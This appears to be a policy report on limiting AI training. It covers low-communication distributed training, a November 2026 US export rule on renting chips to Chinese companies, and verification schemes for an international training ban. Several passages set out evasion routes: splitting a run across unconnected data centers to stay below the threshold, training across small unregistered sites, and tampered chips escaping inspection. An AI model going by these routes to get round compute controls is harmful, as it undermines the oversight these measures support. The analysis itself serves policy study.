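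Training data is also easy to send over long distances. ServerNews describes a test by the Japanese telecom company NTT and the storage company NetApp, in which accelerators trained NTT's 7-billion-parameter Tsuzumi model on data read from remote storage over a 100 Gb/s fiber connection. Training took less than 1 percent longer than with conventional infrastructure, and the distance could reportedly be as much as 3,000 kilometers. The test is sometimes relevant to where companies build, but it doesn't show that training itself can be split between sites, because all the accelerators could be at one site.

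### Does low-communication training work at frontier scale?

The published comparisons with synchronized training are still small. The 5-billion-parameter test of Decoupled DiLoCo used 1 trillion tokens, or about 3 × 10²² operations by the usual rule of thumb. That is about 1 percent of what DeepSeek used for V3 and about 1/3,000 of the reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations in Executive Order 14110. Covenant-72B is larger, but it has less than a fifth of the parameters of the model in the example above. The simulations with 1.2 million chips concern failures, and Google's actual experiments used only thousands of chips.

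DiLoCo appears to compare better with synchronized training as models grow. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) studied how DiLoCo scales, and Rahman draws on it for his assumption that the penalty from averaging separate copies shrinks with model size. In tests of Streaming DiLoCo on models of up to 4 billion parameters, loss fell slightly faster with size than in synchronized training. Longer training also seems to help. A 2-billion-parameter model trained with Decoupled DiLoCo scored 54.4 on text after 26 billion tokens, compared with 55.1 for synchronized training. After 1.3 trillion tokens, the scores were 64.9 for Decoupled DiLoCo and 64.5 for synchronized training.

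Other results are less favorable. In *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025), a variant of DiLoCo did worse than synchronized training on a small open-source language model. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* interprets this result as a sign that later fine-tuning does not repair weaknesses from pretraining. After fine-tuning, its own 5-billion-parameter model scored lower than the synchronized one on a test of knowledge (18.6 compared with 21.4) but much higher in mathematics.

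Using more groups of chips can also reduce the model's quality. Google's 2-billion-parameter model scored an average of 36.8 on image tasks when trained with two groups and 33.6 with 16, although the researchers expect larger models and longer training to reduce the difference. In most of the runs that Rahman models, averaging many copies of the model is the largest source of lost efficiency.

A frontier developer would probably need only a few groups, since each of its sites would be large enough to hold a whole copy of the model. Two to eight sites are within the range where the experiments found little or no loss, so the main uncertainty is whether the results hold for models a hundred times larger. Given the trend with size, a modest loss seems more likely than a failure, but developers have good reason to be cautious because they could lose months of work on a large cluster.

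Spending on very fast links is weak evidence that some companies still prefer synchronized training, because the links are also useful for other work. Any such preference may exist partly because thousands of researchers have spent years tuning synchronized training for existing hardware, as the 2025 paper on Streaming DiLoCo argues.

### What a limit on links between sites would slow

A cap of 100 Gb/s on the total capacity between two sites would make synchronized training of the example model about seven times slower. The developer could avoid most of that slowdown by switching to low-communication training, which would take about 2 to 6 percent longer even if communication did not overlap with computation. Switching would require some engineering work and might reduce the model's quality. The cap would be a much greater obstacle if low-communication training turned out to work badly at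 frontier scale.

To slow low-communication training substantially, a government would have to set the cap at around 1 Gb/s, the speed of a fast home internet connection. Data centers could hardly do ordinary business at that speed. Copying the 800 GB model once would take almost two hours, and backups and cloud services would need the same capacity. Officials could try to limit only training traffic, but encryption would usually prevent them from distinguishing it from other data.

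Even a strict cap would do little to slow inference. It would delay reinforcement learning only when sites had to send new parameters or update the model together, and it would not affect training within one data center. Developers would have more reason to build very large single sites if they could get the power. Governments can find such sites more easily because, as Rahman notes, their size and electricity use make them impossible to hide. He concludes that low-communication training could undermine rules based on registering large clusters, and he recommends countermeasures that include tracking the chips themselves.

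## The November 2026 rule on linked data centers

The US export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 treats separate data centers as one if they operate together, apparently regardless of the speed of the link between them. Suppliers of advanced chips need a license if they know a data center will give companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP, the combined performance of about 758 H100s. Chinese companies had been renting chips abroad that they could not legally buy, and the rule makes this much harder. Lawyers have questioned whether BIS had the power to impose all of the rule and doubt the agency's claim that many of the rentals were already illegal.

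### From country caps to rented chips

The rule replaces a much broader one from the last days of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or AI Diffusion Rule, extended the license requirement for advanced chips to the whole world. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains how the Diffusion Rule treated different countries. Eighteen allies, including Japan and Germany, could receive chips without a license. Many other countries could expect approval up to a national cap, and officials would by default deny licenses for the more sensitive destinations. An individual buyer could also receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license.

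Companies could apply for a single permission to build data centers around the world. American and allied companies that received it had to keep at least 75 percent of their AI computing power in the United States and certain allied countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security measured that share by the "aggregate" TPP of a company's chips, a measure later used in the 2026 rule.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025) complained that officials had written the AI Diffusion Rule without formally consulting the industry, and called the rule "poorly calibrated". It also rejected BIS's assurance that the rule would leave the vast majority of AI technology unaffected. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The replacement came 18 months later.

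Meanwhile, the rental business grew. In October 2023, BIS had banned unlicensed exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. But National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the rule did not expressly mention selling such an entity the use of the chips as a service. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand joined the top ten importers of AI chips, partly because operators there built data centers to serve Chinese customers. Smugglers probably sent some of the chips on to China.

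In March 2026 the press reported draft rules on accelerators and networking hardware. The data center controls that BIS issued in November apply to advanced chips, to computers and other goods that contain them, and to related software and technology. The rule restricts linked computing, but it does not normally cover the ordinary switches and optical modules used to link data centers.

### BIS's reasons

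The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wants to stop companies from renting chips to get around the limits on buying them. In the rule's preamble, it warns that large amounts of computing power can train and run models for military and intelligence work, such as cyber-espionage, disinformation and designing weapons of mass destruction. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension" of the existing ones, since a Chinese company already needed a license to have the same chips shipped to its own data center abroad.

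This reasoning is persuasive about the computing, because an H100 trains a model equally well whether the developer owns or rents it. But a government can later cut off access to rented chips, while it can hardly recover chips already in Shanghai. Officials will review applications under the new control case by case instead of presuming denial, which leaves room for this argument.

The rule uses "Super Intelligence", or "SI", where earlier rules used "AI". BIS explains in a footnote that it took the terms from Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. Only the name has changed, so an "SI semiconductor" is an accelerator of the kind BIS has controlled since 2022, and an "SI model" does not need to surpass human abilities.

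The Bureau of Industry and Security also said in its press release that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this as a sign that parts of the government disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

### Who needs a license

Suppose a Taiwanese company sells servers with 2,000 H100s to a data center in Japan and knows that the operator will rent half of them to Alibaba. Alibaba would have access to about 15.8 million TPP, so the seller would need a license under the new section 744.24 of the export regulations. If the operator rented only 500 chips to Alibaba and had no other customers from China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, the total would be 7.9 million TPP and the seller would not need a license. The threshold applies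 to the total TPP these customers can use, regardless of the data center's size.

The operator may need a license too. If it rents all 2,000 chips to Japanese companies at first and signs a contract with Alibaba a year later, BIS treats the new use as a transfer within Japan, even though the chips stay in the same racks. The requirement applies to whoever has the chips, including a company that had no part in the original sale. Exporters who ship chips without a license must warn the recipient about this requirement, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

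A Chinese company cannot necessarily avoid the rule by using an intermediary. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) lists three cases in which the computing still counts even though the data center's direct customer is not from a restricted country: the customer trains models for a company from a restricted country, takes part in such training, or provides models to such a company.

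The third case could be very broad. A Japanese developer might train a model on 2,000 rented H100s and then sell access to thousands of companies, one of them in Shanghai. It is unclear whether the data center should count all the chips that trained the model or only the few that process the Shanghai company's requests.

The rule applies to data centers abroad even if American companies run them. It does not cover data centers in the United States, because chips installed there have never left the country. A Chinese company could therefore rent 10,000 H100s in Texas from a willing provider without triggering this control.

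### Checking the customer's customers

To show that they did not know of a prohibited use, chip suppliers must now obtain information about how a data center checks its customers. Those checks have to cover direct or indirect ownership or control of the customers by anyone based in China, Macau or the other restricted countries. If the data center cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead.

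The license requirement depends on where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered, so data centers have to check more than this test seems to need. A Singapore startup with a 20 percent Chinese shareholder may fall outside the license requirement, but the data center still has to ask about the shareholder. BIS says it wants to prevent companies from escaping the rule through restructurings and spinoffs. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) interprets the instructions as extending the idea of an ultimate parent from ownership to control. On that reading, the startup could be covered if the minority shareholder controlled it in practice.

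Data centers often sell computing to companies that resell it, and their contracts may give them no right to ask about the final users. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects some data centers to need new contract terms. Better contracts will not expose every hidden buyer, though. Huawei, for example, obtained chips from TSMC by buying through another company.

### The exemption for recommender systems

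A data center does not need a license for computing that it provides only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. BIS considers these systems less of a security threat. The exporter has to report the arrangement, and the system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest things. Systems that generate new content do not qualify.

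Recommender systems and language models can run on the same accelerators. A Chinese social media company might rent 5,000 H100s and use them to rank videos during the day, leaving them free at night. If it then used them to train a language model, the exemption would end, but neither the number of chips nor their TPP would reveal the change. The data center's operator might notice it from the software or a change in network traffic, but only by monitoring what customers do, which many cloud companies promise not to do.

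### Existing customers and the five new countries

Data centers that already provided a "significant volume" of computing to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a license, or they "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculates the deadline as 17 February 2027 and stresses that applying by then is not enough. BIS did not define "significant volume" for this purpose, but WilmerHale assumes it means the 12 million threshold.

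A separate part of the rule requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use the chips. American companies and their subsidiaries are exempt if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore import H100s into Malaysia without a license for that destination, but it needs one under section 744.24 if it plans to rent more than 757 of them to Chinese customers.

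Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates as a new destination, although BIS names only the five in its summary. Exports to the Emirates already needed a license under the 2023 rule, so the new rule may mainly change which companies are exempt there.

BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion. It might restrict imports from them, require licenses for more chip exports to them, or put companies involved in evasion on the Entity List. The same rule made it harder for Chinese chip designers to have advanced processors made at foreign factories, which had been another way to get computing power without buying American chips.

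### How much computing the threshold allows

The table shows how many chips a data center can make available to restricted companies before it exceeds 12 million aggregate TPP. The first three rows come from National Law Review. The last row uses Nvidia's planned 4-bit training speed for the VR200.

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
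| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| VR200 | about 140,000 | 86 |

Del Sozzo and colleagues' figures imply a TPP of 56,000 for the B300, slightly higher than the one used here, which would reduce the number of chips to 215. The result for the VR200 is less certain, because 61 chips would be enough if BIS counted the higher speed that Nvidia gives for inference. A rack of 72 would then exceed the threshold, but at the training speed it would fall about 16 percent short. If TPP keeps doubling every 17 months, about 32 of the best chips will be enough four years after the B300.

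A data center at the threshold is small compared with those that train leading models. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, 758 H100s need little more than 1 megawatt. In May 2025 BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts, enough for about 6,700 H100s. WilmerHale calls the new threshold "notably low" because the AI Diffusion Rule let companies export more than twice as much without a license. The comparison is inexact, since the old limit applied to each year's shipments to one buyer and the new one applies to the chips that restricted companies can use at any one time.

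Still, at the speed per chip that DeepSeek achieved, 758 H100s could repeat the main training run for its V3 model in about five months. At 35 percent of their peak speed, they would take around 12 years to reach the 10²⁶ operations in the revoked Executive Order 14110. The H100 figures in Huawei's comparison suggest that 758 chips could generate about 1.6 million tokens per second with DeepSeek's R1 model. The threshold therefore allows a restricted company to do serious research or run a fairly large service, but not to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

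Because TPP measures speed, the threshold does not limit the total amount of computing a customer receives. A Chinese company that rents 2,000 H100s for a week exceeds it, while one that rents 750 for a year stays below it despite getting almost 20 times as many chip-hours. Limiting speed makes some sense for training large models, since a developer who needs five months for each run will fall behind one who needs a week. It makes less sense for inference, where a steady supply of computing is often more useful than a short burst.

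### When data centers count as linked

An operator could easily avoid a limit that applied to each building separately. Two sites that each rent 500 H100s to the same Chinese company provide 7.9 million TPP apiece, but if they are linked, they provide 15.8 million together and need a license. The same is true of two sites with 150 B300s each, which provide 8.1 million TPP separately and 16.2 million together.

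The rule counts computing across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster paraphrases the definition as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole". Sharing resources means a job can use chips at either site. Balancing workloads means software sends each job to the site with spare capacity, and replicating data means the sites keep copies of the same files. The link can be purely digital, so the operator does not need its own cable between the sites.

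No law firm that has summarized the definition mentions a minimum bandwidth or a maximum distance. Unlike earlier cluster definitions, this one is based on what the sites do together. An operator cannot escape it by slowing its links if the sites still work as one system. This matters because developers can now train one model over quite slow connections.

However, a functional test is harder to apply. A supplier can check port speeds against an invoice, but it cannot tell from the hardware whether two sites balance workloads. It has to ask the operator, whose software can change at any time. An operator could also link two sites years after buying the chips and cross the threshold without adding customers.

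The rule may be hardest to apply to ordinary cloud computing. Cloud companies routinely copy customers' files between sites so that a fire at one does not destroy the only copy. Katten describes linked sites as those that share resources, balance workloads *or* replicate data, whereas Morrison Foerster and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer write *and*. If any one of the three were enough, a nightly backup might link two otherwise unrelated data centers. The table applies both versions to two sites that each rent 500 H100s to the same Chinese company.

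| Arrangement | All three functions required | Any one function enough |
|---|---|---|
| Two unconnected operators | not linked | not linked |
| One operator that copies backups between the sites | not linked | possibly linked |
| One operator with common storage and software that assigns jobs to either site | linked | linked |
| Two operators, with the customer training one model across both sites | unclear | possibly linked |

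The phrase "as a unified whole" favors a narrower reading, since a site that only stores another's backups does not operate as one with it. Holland & Knight similarly describes linked sites as "a single pooled resource". But even the narrower reading could cover most of a large cloud company's network, because such companies often let customers manage several regions from one account, move work between them and keep copies of data in each.

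Operators can limit the effect by separating customers. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider keeping Chinese customers' computing separate. If a Chinese company's jobs can run only on a fixed group of 500 H100s, the operator can argue that the company has access to 7.9 million TPP, however many other chips the network contains. This wastes some capacity, because the operator can't move the company's jobs to idle chips elsewhere or let other customers use idle chips in the group.

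The rule also leaves open whether to add up the computing power rented to different customers. If a data center rents 400 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese companies, each has access to 6.3 million TPP, but together they have 12.7 million. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds no clear answer in the rule. Adding the two amounts would fit the goal of limiting what China as a whole can do, but two competing companies are unlikely to train a model together.

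The last row of the table shows the most promising way around the threshold. A Chinese company could rent 2,048 H100s, as many chips as DeepSeek used for V3, from three unconnected operators, about 683 from each, and stay below 12 million TPP at every site. It could then use low-communication training to train one model across all three. The customer has arguably linked the sites digitally and made them replicate the model, but each operator would see only its own third of the chips and might not know of any violation. BIS could address this by counting all the computing a company rents worldwide, but it would then need information from every provider.

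The rule already applies, but BIS is accepting comments on it until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the method of adding up computing power as key issues for companies to consider commenting on.

### Can BIS regulate a service?

For years BIS told companies that export controls did not apply to selling computing power. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. BIS reasoned that the seller does not ship or transmit any goods, software or technology to the user. For example, a Chinese researcher who ran a program on a computer in Singapore received only the results.

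BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let it restrict foreign adversaries' access to controlled technology through cloud services. *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026) reported that the House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in January 2026, but it has not become law. WilmerHale argues that BIS apparently thought it needed the bill, and finds it unclear whether existing law authorizes every part of the rule.

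BIS can reply that it regulates the chips, not the service. The license requirement applies to exporting or transferring an accelerator for a particular use, much as the 2022 supercomputer restriction did. US export law also counts a change in an item's end use within a foreign country as a transfer. Support for the bill does not prove that BIS lacked the power, because an agency may want Congress to settle a doubtful question in its favor.

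The strength of this reply depends on the transaction. It is strong for new shipments, where a seller knows at the time of sale that a data center will serve Alibaba. It is also fairly strong for an operator that switches its chips from Japanese to Chinese customers, because the chips' use changes. It is weakest for a data center that has served the same Chinese company since 2025. Nobody is moving the chips or changing their use, so it is hard to say which transfer would need a license. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition the 90-day licenses would exempt such data centers from. That may be why BIS threatens them with "future export restrictions", which it could impose on their next chip purchases without proving that the existing service is illegal.

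### Did the 2023 rule already cover rentals?

BIS claims that some of the rentals were illegal long before November 2026. It now says that the words "for an entity" in the October 2023 rule always covered shipments on behalf of a restricted company. That would include shipments to a data center if the company had bought the chips through others, or if it was the main remote user, with more than 50 percent of the total computing. BIS advises companies that broke the rule to report themselves.

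As BIS interprets it, this older control has no minimum size, so it can apply to data centers below the new threshold. The table shows how the two tests apply to a data center with one Chinese customer.

| H100s rented to the Chinese company | Total H100s in the data center | New threshold exceeded | Over 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 600 | no | yes |
| 600 | 10,000 | no | no |
| 4,000 | 10,000 | yes | no |
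| 6,000 | 10,000 | yes | yes |

The wording gives BIS some support. A data center built to serve one Chinese company is, in an ordinary sense, "for" that company, and if "for" covered only chips delivered to the company or its subsidiaries, "to" would have been enough. But few people seem to have understood it that way at the time. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explained the similar phrase "to or for any company" as a measure against foreign subsidiaries and branches. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says the existing rules "arguably did not prevent" remote access, and Wiley Rein states that they did not bar it.

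BIS's earlier conduct also weakens the claim, because the agency had told companies twice that computing services were outside its rules and does not seem to have publicly corrected this in 2023. The 50 percent figure is another problem, because companies could hardly have inferred it from the words "for an entity". Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deployments "contestable". The broad reading is plausible for a data center that a Chinese company secretly paid for and used alone. It is much less convincing for an operator that followed the published guidance and sold 55 percent of its capacity to one Chinese customer.

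Such an operator must now decide whether to disclose the arrangement. If it does, it may receive a lighter penalty, but it concedes a violation that a court might not have found. If it says nothing, it still has to answer any chip supplier that asks about its customers, and those suppliers must be ready to pass the information on to BIS.

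## Proposals to limit chip networks under an international agreement

US export controls keep advanced chips from particular buyers but don't limit the size of the models American companies can train. Some researchers have proposed an international agreement that would stop very large training runs everywhere, including in the countries that design and make the chips. Most accelerators would stay in data centers and keep running existing models. To prevent them from training new models, governments could allow fast links only within small groups of chips.

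Much of this work comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers think that building AI far smarter than people could lead to human extinction and that developers are not on track to make it safe. Rahman, whose study of low-communication training directly challenges some of these proposals, also works at MIRI, so critics and proposers largely share the same goal.

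An export agency mostly has to catch smugglers and buyers who hide their identity, but under an agreement between the United States and China, each government would have to check data centers that the other controls and might be using for a secret project. Neither would want foreign inspectors to see its models, code or data. A limit on network links suits this situation because inspectors could check it largely by looking at cables.

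### Pods with slow outside links

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests dividing data centers into pods of about 128 chips. Chips within a pod could exchange data at 400 Gb/s or more, while each pod's connection to everything else would run at 1 Mb/s. This is meant to make a large training run take about 100 times as long as on a normal network, so a three-month run would take about 25 years.

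Inference could continue because text takes up far less space than gradients. Scher and Thiergart's example is Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with one copy of the model on every 128 H100s. At 16 bits each, the gradients for its 405 billion parameters fill about 810 GB, and Meta's chips finished a training step every 6.2 seconds. Each pod would therefore have to send and receive about 131 GB/s. For inference, a pod might read 40,000 tokens per second. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits can identify each one, and the whole stream needs only 85 KB/s.

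Low-communication training narrows this gap. Scher and Thiergart assume a developer could exchange gradients 100 times less often and compress them 100-fold, which would cut traffic 10,000-fold.

| Traffic across a pod's outside link | Speed in each direction |
|---|---|
| Training, gradients exchanged in every step | 131,000,000 KB/s |
| Low-communication training | 13,100 KB/s |
| Proposed limit (1 Mb/s) | 125 KB/s |
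| Inference, incoming text | 85 KB/s |
| Inference, outgoing text | 17 KB/s |

At the proposed limit, one exchange of compressed gradients would take about 18 hours instead of 10 minutes. The slowdown depends on the training method. Scher and Thiergart took their compression figure from fine-tuning experiments, and the Covenant-72B run has since achieved 146-fold compression in pretraining. At that level of compression, training would be about 70 times slower instead of 100 times slower.

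Regulators could respond to better training methods by lowering the limit, but 125 KB/s is already close to what inference requires. They could set a somewhat lower limit if operators compressed the text. Scher and Thiergart think less than one bit per token would probably be enough, which would reduce the incoming stream to about 5 KB/s.

Developers could also try pipeline parallelism, which puts different layers of the model in different pods. Each token would then cross the link as thousands of numbers. At 5,000 16-bit numbers per token, a 1 Mb/s link could carry only 12.5 tokens per second. Even if compression raised that to 1,250, training would be about 2,000 times slower than Meta's run.

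Larger pods run large models more efficiently, but they can also train larger models on their own. Huawei's test of DeepSeek-R1 on the CloudMatrix ran one copy of the model across 160 accelerators, which a limit of 128 per pod would have ruled out. Very small pods could restrict inference as well as training. Llama 3.1 405B does not fit on eight H100s at 16 bits, so an operator using pods of four chips could show that it was not running such a model efficiently.

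### What inspectors would check

Each pod would have network equipment with a physical switch between the slow and fast settings. Inspectors would make random visits, and cameras would record the switches and cables between visits. Inspectors would also have to monitor the supply of approved cables to make sure none were faster than they appeared. They might enclose pods in metal to block radio signals. None of this would require access to a company's code, data or models.

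The slow setting would make some ordinary tasks impractical. Loading the 810 GB Llama model at 1 Mb/s would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest occasionally allowing the fast setting, perhaps once every 48 hours. At 400 Gb/s, the model would load in about 16 seconds. Inspectors would need some control over what crossed the link during that time, but Scher and Thiergart leave these details to later work.

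Text services could otherwise continue much as before, but images, audio and video might exceed the limit. Pods that generate them would need closer supervision or might have to stop. A change in how developers train models would be a more serious problem. If most of the computing in training goes into generating data or attempting tasks, as it can in reinforcement learning, the pods could do that part at full speed, and only the updates to the model would be slow. Scher and Thiergart accept that link limits might then do little to slow training.

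Scher and Thiergart rate the approach as highly feasible and think it could be ready in under two years, since it needs only modest changes to existing network equipment. It would also be easy to reverse. Governments could restore fast links if large training runs became safe, but a country that left the agreement could restore them too. They cite the US withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal as an example of how quickly a government's priorities can change.

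### Building the limit into the hardware

Manufacturers could make the limit more permanent by building it into the chips. Scher and Thiergart credit Kulp and colleagues (2024) with the idea of a "fixed set", a group of chips that leaves the factory with fast links among its members and restricted links to other chips. Nvidia's H800 shows that a manufacturer can permanently slow a chip's links. A fixed set is harder to make, because each chip has to restrict its links to outside chips but not its links to other members of the set.

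Fixed sets would shift some of the inspectors' work from data centers to factories. Governments could not easily change the size of a set after production, and the method would not affect chips already in use. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) include fixed sets in their plan for a "Compute Pause Button", a system for halting training runs above an agreed size. They took most of their list of mechanisms from Scher and Thiergart, so this is not independent support. They prefer to count operations because they consider link speed too complex and variable to be the main trigger for a pause.

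Hardware-enabled guarantees would keep the limit inside the hardware but make it adjustable. A second "guarantee processor" would monitor the AI chip's instructions and data. Both would sit in a sealed enclosure that disables the chip if someone tampers with it. The guarantee processor could create a pod without special cables by controlling which other chips the AI chip exchanges data with. It could also count the AI chip's operations and stop the chip at an agreed total.

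Rival governments would all have to trust this processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the governments could design it together and require a justification for every design choice, which would make it harder to hide a weakness. If they could not cooperate that closely, each bloc could supply its own processor, and the device would lock whenever the processors disagreed. Each bloc could also build its own enclosure, one inside the other. Aarne and Petrie argue that the extra cost would be tolerable if, for example, security rose from 5 to 10 percent of the chip's cost.

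Inspectors would also have to make sure that factories followed the design. One safeguard would be to test a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000, in great detail. If a factory had secretly altered *n* devices, the chance of picking at least one of them would be:

1 − (1 − 1/1,000)ⁿ

This gives about 10 percent for 100 altered devices, 63 percent for 1,000 and over 99 percent for 5,000. Sampling would therefore work fairly well against a plan to build a large secret cluster, provided that the tests could detect an altered device, but badly against someone who needed only a few. Aarne and Petrie note that a single compromised device might be enough to copy a powerful model out of the system.

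### How ready the mechanisms are

In 2026, Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale from currently deployable to speculative. The mechanisms most needed to verify a treaty were the least mature. They include counting operations on the chip, cryptographic proof of how a company trained a model, and enforcement built into hardware.

Governments could already use cloud companies' billing records and rough measurements of electricity use to monitor compliance. Software that distinguishes AI training from other work has reached 95 percent accuracy in tests, but no one has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their activity, and treaty inspectors would have to expect such disguise.

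Counting operations on the chip still needs research, though the chip has enough space for the circuits. One design would add 10,000 security blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each, which together would equal less than 1 percent of the H100's 80 billion transistors. The H100 already has counters for operations and NVLink traffic, but Ansari considers them the weakest option against a hostile owner, because Nvidia built them for debugging and firmware can access them. A guarantee processor in an enclosure would be easier to protect, but no one has published how much passing all the chip's data through another processor would slow the chip.

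Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms, and that another 4 years would pass before enough chips had them. By that estimate, a program that began in 2026 would finish between late 2031 and 2034. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic. They expect it to take 1 to 3 years to add a secure processor and enclosure to existing chips, and 2 to 5 years to replace most chips with more secure ones.

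The delay matters because these schemes depend on inspectors watching a small number of chip factories, and Ansari warns that production may become less concentrated over a similar period. He would accept hardware that reliably shows signs of tampering, which is how international nuclear inspections work, instead of waiting for hardware that no one can break into. Pods based on ordinary network equipment would avoid most of the wait, so they seem more realistic for an agreement in the next few years.

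### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft agreement. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of what DeepSeek used for V3. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Additional training of existing models could use up to 10²³ operations.

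To enforce these limits, governments would have 120 days to place every "covered chip cluster" in a declared facility under continuous monitoring. Owners could keep their chips, but small clusters might have to move to larger data centers. A cluster is covered if it exceeds the equivalent of 16 H100s in either processing performance (a TPP of 253,184) or memory (1,280 GB). The draft defines an H100-equivalent as a TPP of 15,824, which differs from the 15,832 calculated earlier because of rounding.

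Scher and colleagues set the limit at 16 partly because of how long illegal training would take. At half their peak 8-bit speed, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. They also wanted to avoid restricting hobbyists, and 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They call their numbers best guesses and think the limit might have to be lowered to eight.

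Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers exceed 25 Gb/s in total, or if they work on jobs together. Executive Order 14110, by contrast, required both a single site and fast links. The third condition, working on jobs together, resembles the definition of linked data centers in the November 2026 rule.

The draft would let the coalition's technical body restrict link speeds and delays between chips, as well as processing speed, memory bandwidth and number formats, but it does not set a pod size. Limiting pods to 128 H100s would not be enough to enforce the ban, because one such pod, running at 35 percent of its 16-bit peak, would reach 10²⁴ operations in less than nine months. Inspectors would need smaller pods or other ways of checking how companies used the pods.

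### Gaming cards and the US threshold

The draft has no general exemption for consumer graphics cards. It defines AI chips to include hardware that owners can adapt for AI, and relies on cluster size to exclude ordinary users. The table shows how many chips of each type would exceed the limits.

| Chip | Chips needed to exceed the processing limit | Chips needed to exceed the memory limit |
|---|---|---|
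| H100 | 17 | 17 |
| H200 | 17 | 10 |
| H20 | 107 | 14 |
| Ascend 910C | 21 | 11 |
| RTX 4090 (gaming) | 48 | 54 |

Someone with one or two gaming cards is far below both limits. But an internet café with 50 RTX 4090s would exceed the processing limit, and because the cards are in the same place, the café would count as a covered cluster under a literal reading of the draft. Scher and colleagues leave a more precise definition of AI chips to an annex. Governments would also make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of AI chips, in case buyers used them to build new clusters.

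The US threshold of 12 million aggregate TPP is about 47 times as high as the draft's processing limit. It also applies only to computing for restricted companies, whereas the draft would require monitoring of 17 H100s whether they were in Texas or Shanghai. The thresholds differ in size because the rules have different aims. A restricted company would reach the US threshold with 758 H100s, which would take years to train a frontier model but could reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 15 days.

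### The dispute over low-communication training

Rahman concludes that the draft's cluster limit would not stop a determined developer. In his simulations, groups of chips too small to require monitoring could train a model together over ordinary internet connections. The hardware would cost less than $2 million for 10²⁴ operations, about $31 million for 10²⁵, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, and $3.8 billion for 10²⁶.

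The lower figures are more convincing than the highest one. The main efficiency estimates come from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, and the larger simulations go far beyond that scale. Rahman also allows up to two years for training, giving investigators a long time to notice it. Even then, a model trained this way with 10²⁶ operations would be only about as good as one trained with 2 × 10²⁵ in a single cluster.

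Scher and Thiergart also see low-communication training as a threat to link limits and perhaps to any control based on chips, but they doubt that it will ever reduce training traffic to the level of ordinary text. Rahman, by contrast, considers limits on a site's internet speed largely ineffective.

These views concern different chips, so they conflict less than they seem to. Scher and Thiergart want to slow the links of chips that inspectors have already found. Rahman considers unregistered chips at sites that look like ordinary broadband customers. A government can install a slow switch in a declared data center, but it can hardly reduce everyone's internet connection to 1 Mb/s. Rahman's estimates suggest that slow links would be a serious obstacle if governments could impose them. He estimates that reducing each site's connection from 100 to 10 Mb/s raises the cost of reaching 10²⁵ operations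 from $31 million to $2.8 billion.

An advantage of fixed sets of chips is that a low enough limit on outside links, built in at the factory, would apply even at sites that inspectors never found. However, such chips would take years to replace the existing ones, and a high limit on outside links would hardly slow training methods that need little communication.

Rahman prefers countermeasures aimed at the chips themselves, such as a registry of owners and transfers that covers most of the world's chips. Training across many small sites wastes computing power, so a developer needs more chips than it would in one data center, and such a registry would make it hard to collect that many unnoticed. He also recommends rewards and protection for whistleblowers, inspections of suspicious sites, and financial investigations.

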